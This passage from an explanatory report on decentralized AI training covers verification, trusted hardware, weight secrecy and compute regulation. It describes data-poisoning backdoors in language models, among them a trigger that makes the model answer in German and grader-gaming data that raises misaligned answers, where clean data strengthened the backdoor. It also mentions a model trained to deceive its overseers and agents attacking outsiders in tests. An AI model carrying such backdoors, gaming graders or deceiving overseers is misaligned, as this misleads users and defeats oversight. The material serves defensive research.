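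A stricter check is to repeat the work. In *Verde* (2025), several servers run the same training program, and if their results differ, a dispute procedure determines which is correct. The system fixes the order in which GPUs add numbers, so results from honest servers match exactly, without the rounding differences that SETI@home had to allow for.

Running every computation twice at least doubles the cost, from about $1.3 million to $2.6 million for the work in Covenant-72B. BOINC saved money by checking reliable volunteers' work only occasionally, but Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that random checks can come too late when an attack damages training within a few steps. Recomputation also confirms only that participants ran the agreed program. If the agreed data is poisoned, machines that run the program correctly will all produce the same backdoor.

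Trusted hardware gives similar assurance without repeating the work. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts data with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also produces a signed record of the software it loaded, which a remote user can check before sending anything. On Nvidia's GPUs, this protects the model's weights, prompts and activations, even as they move between chips.

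The machine's owner can still stop the job, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes, and trusted hardware doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks on the chips. In 2025, researchers also disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a machine's main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require physical access to the machine, so trusted hardware is much safer in a guarded data center than in a stranger's home, where an open network needs it most.

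Pluralis relied on software checks for its public run. Avraham and colleagues describe a gatekeeper that can check whether a new machine is running the unmodified program before issuing a temporary credential, which Pluralis can decline to renew. This makes it easier to exclude a contributor known to misbehave, but Pluralis cannot inspect or control the contributors' machines.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

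*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Developers often check training data before using it, but they might wrongly expect clean data to dilute any poison they miss.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

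Number lists can carry such a habit because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the output of another copy of itself, even when the output seems unrelated. But the team found the same pattern without subliminal learning. The table shows how often the behavior appeared when the trigger was present:

| Experiment | Behavior | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
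| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a grader | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier | Reads marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't learn from them alone which one goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent, and then doesn't use German in ordinary conversations about other things. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the model learns to link German to the name instead.

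Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76. The formula doesn't explain every result, since one model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

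The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models, mostly with adapters, and from the image classifier. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or in a large model. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German backdoor completely.

An organizer could test each contributor's data separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor in the combined model. Gauntlet might have the same weakness because it tests updates one at a time, although Clarke and colleagues did not test training split among participants. Organizers therefore need to test the model trained on the full mixture, including with prompts that resemble unusual parts of the training data. In the experiment on gaming a grader, misaligned answers increased only under a prompt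 like the one used in training, so ordinary tests would have missed the change.

If someone discovered a backdoor later, the organizers could search an archive of past updates for its source and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Covenant-72B's cloud storage recorded the time of each upload. Storing all the updates the network used, at about 2 GB each, would take roughly 210,000 GB, a hundredth of what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope.

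### Which experiments can strangers' machines run?

Without trusted hardware, the owner of a machine can read everything on it. If a model is split between machines, the machine with the first layers still receives the text itself, and the others receive activations, from which a probe may be able to extract information about the text.

Leaked test questions can ruin an evaluation. If they end up in the training data of later models, a high score may show only that a model has memorized the answers. A network can limit the damage by sending each machine a few questions, but with more machines, a leak somewhere becomes more likely. If each of n machines independently has a probability p of leaking its data:

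probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 300 machines independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks is 26 percent. If 3,000 questions are divided equally among the machines, one leak exposes ten of them. Model weights are harder to protect this way, because a machine that runs the whole model needs all the weights, so a single leak can expose all of them.

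A central cluster is easier to guard because it has a locked building, few administrators and records of who used what. But an intruder or a dishonest administrator could steal material from many projects at once. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive projects on separate machines, which is practical for one cluster but not for hundreds of homes.

These differences suggest a rough division of work:

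| Experiment | Run it on an open network? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public test questions on an open-weight model | Yes | Nothing is secret |
| Small dictionaries for open-weight models | Yes | The results are meant for publication |
| Adapters trained on published, low-risk data | Yes | Anyone can already repeat the training |
| Unpublished test questions | No | A leak could spoil the test |
| Strong models trained to help with hacking or weapons | No | A stolen copy could cause serious harm |
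| New ways around a current model's safeguards | No | Someone could use them before the developer fixes the problem |
| Agents with hacking tools | No | They could attack the owner's network or, as in AISI's tests, outsiders |
| A company's unreleased model or confidential records | No | Sharing them would break the terms of access |

The security risk is least clear for models that researchers deliberately make faulty. A half-billion-parameter model that gives bad medical advice adds little danger when its training recipe is already public, but a strong model trained to deceive its overseers might help someone with bad intentions. Before using an open network, a group should ask what the experiment would let a stranger do that available material does not.

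Universities that pool machines in a private network can sign confidentiality agreements. Such a network suits moderately sensitive work, although it is only as secure as its least secure member.

### Models that no participant holds in full

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes how Pluralis would keep a model's full weights secret even from its contributors, who would share the income from selling access to it. Each participant holds only one stage of the model, but someone could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

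To prevent this, the network keeps changing how neighboring stages fit together. Let V be the last matrix of weights in one stage and U the first matrix in the next. The network picks a random invertible matrix T and applies:

V ← V × T

U ← T⁻¹ × U

T and T⁻¹ cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but old and new stages don't match. For example, if one stage multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, the result is 6 times the input. The network could change these factors to 10 and 0.6, which also give 6, but someone who combined the old 2 with the new 0.6 would get 1.2. After each change, the network discards T.

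In tests with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. A change every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3 percent and training by 1.6 percent. A thief could retrain mismatched stages until they worked together, but this took at least 60 percent as many tokens as training from scratch. If the same held for Covenant-72B, a thief would spend about $780,000 on computing to reproduce $1.3 million of work.

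The protection depends on no one controlling a large share of the network. Pluralis-8B did not meet that condition because the company ran machines in every stage and so had all the pieces. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized in this sense.

Unextractable weights would make some misuse harder. Nobody could download the model and train away its safeguards, and the network could cut off an abusive user. But the network would also control whether researchers got the access they needed to look for a backdoor. A company can decide on its own to give an evaluator its model's weights. In an unextractable network, the holders of every stage of the model would have to cooperate at the same time, and those who earn money from the model would have a reason to refuse.

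Interpretability research would also be harder, because each change of T alters the activations that pass between layers, so a probe fitted before the change would no longer work. The outputs of individual neurons inside a layer stay the same, because T cancels out before they are computed. The network could therefore offer a service like NDIF for experiments on neurons. It could also translate the other activations into a fixed form for approved researchers. Long and colleagues point out that the code and training data can remain public, which would let outsiders investigate where a behavior came from. Outsiders would still need the network's permission to test their explanations inside the model.

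### Why rules based on compute assume large data centers

Regulators can't easily tell how dangerous a model will be before its developer trains it, but they can estimate the compute it will need. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer.

Such rules are easier to enforce when large training runs need large data centers. The largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). An inspector can find a site like that and identify its owner. A server with eight B200s, the minimum for a Covenant-72B participant, draws only about 14 kilowatts and fits in an ordinary server room.

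Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centers, so regulators still deal with a single developer. In decentralized training, many owners contribute machines without a central coordinator. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote, but some developers said they aimed to.

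One concern is that a developer could divide a large training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total computing used. A truly decentralized network might also have no one who could shut it down, since it could keep running after any participant left. And if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, decentralized projects could become another way for powerful models to spread.

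The projects so far have depended on identifiable parties, so a government that wanted to oversee or stop one would have known whom to contact. Covenant-72B relied on its organizers, Cloudflare's storage and Bittensor's payments, and Pluralis admitted each contributor to its run.

### Are decentralized runs too small to matter?

The main reply is that decentralized training runs are far smaller than frontier runs, and Epoch AI doubts any organizer can gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Kryś and colleagues agree that the new methods do not reduce the compute a strong model needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any useful method themselves.

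Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz also consider the fears overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even with all their sites combined. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. This is a better answer to the concern about companies with several data centers than to the concern about thousands of small owners.

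Comparing decentralized runs with the frontier also leaves out fixed regulatory thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A similar run with about 350 participants and 2,800 B200s could reach that threshold in the same 91 days, if adding participants did not make training less efficient. Renting H100s to supply the same compute would cost roughly $27 million. If the compute used in the largest decentralized runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's release in March 2026, they would cross the threshold in early 2028 while still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that such projects limit the reach of rules whose enforcement depends on large data centers.

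Whether this matters depends on what a model of that size can do by then. If companies already offer much stronger open-weight models, a weaker one adds little risk. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized projects by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists.

Reinforcement learning weakens compute thresholds in a different way. The modest run on Kimi K3.1 Pro described earlier would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/47,000 of the EU threshold, because Moonshot has already done the pretraining. A much longer run could change the model's abilities considerably and still use comparatively little compute. Reinforcement learning is also easier to decentralize, but anyone with enough money can do it on a rented cluster, so the problem comes more from open weights and cheaper training than from decentralization.

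### Proposed responses

Kryś and colleagues suggest three ways to detect runs split among several providers: identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing, monitoring of how customers use the machines, and mechanisms built into the chips. According to Transformer, providers could also share information, so that someone who rented a moderate amount from each of five companies would not be mistaken for five small customers.

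Identity checks would work best for projects like Covenant-72B, whose participants needed expensive data-center GPUs. They would do little about gaming GPUs that people already own, although matching that scale takes many more of them. Monitoring and chip mechanisms could cover more machines, but they would also let companies or governments see more of private research. Kryś and colleagues describe work on these methods as preliminary.

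They also suggest that export controls could cover networking equipment inside servers and the speed of GPU memory, not just the chips' computing power. Fast connections inside each server still matter even when the links between servers are slow. For capabilities that spread anyway, they support research on making society more resilient.

Regulators would have to weigh these risks against the benefits of decentralized training. It could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and let owners of private data help train a model without handing the data over. Safety research needs far less compute than the rules target. Even Britain's largest open access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, provides about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent of peak speed, less than a sixth of the EU threshold. So governments could set reporting thresholds well above what most safety projects need and still cover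 the largest decentralized runs.
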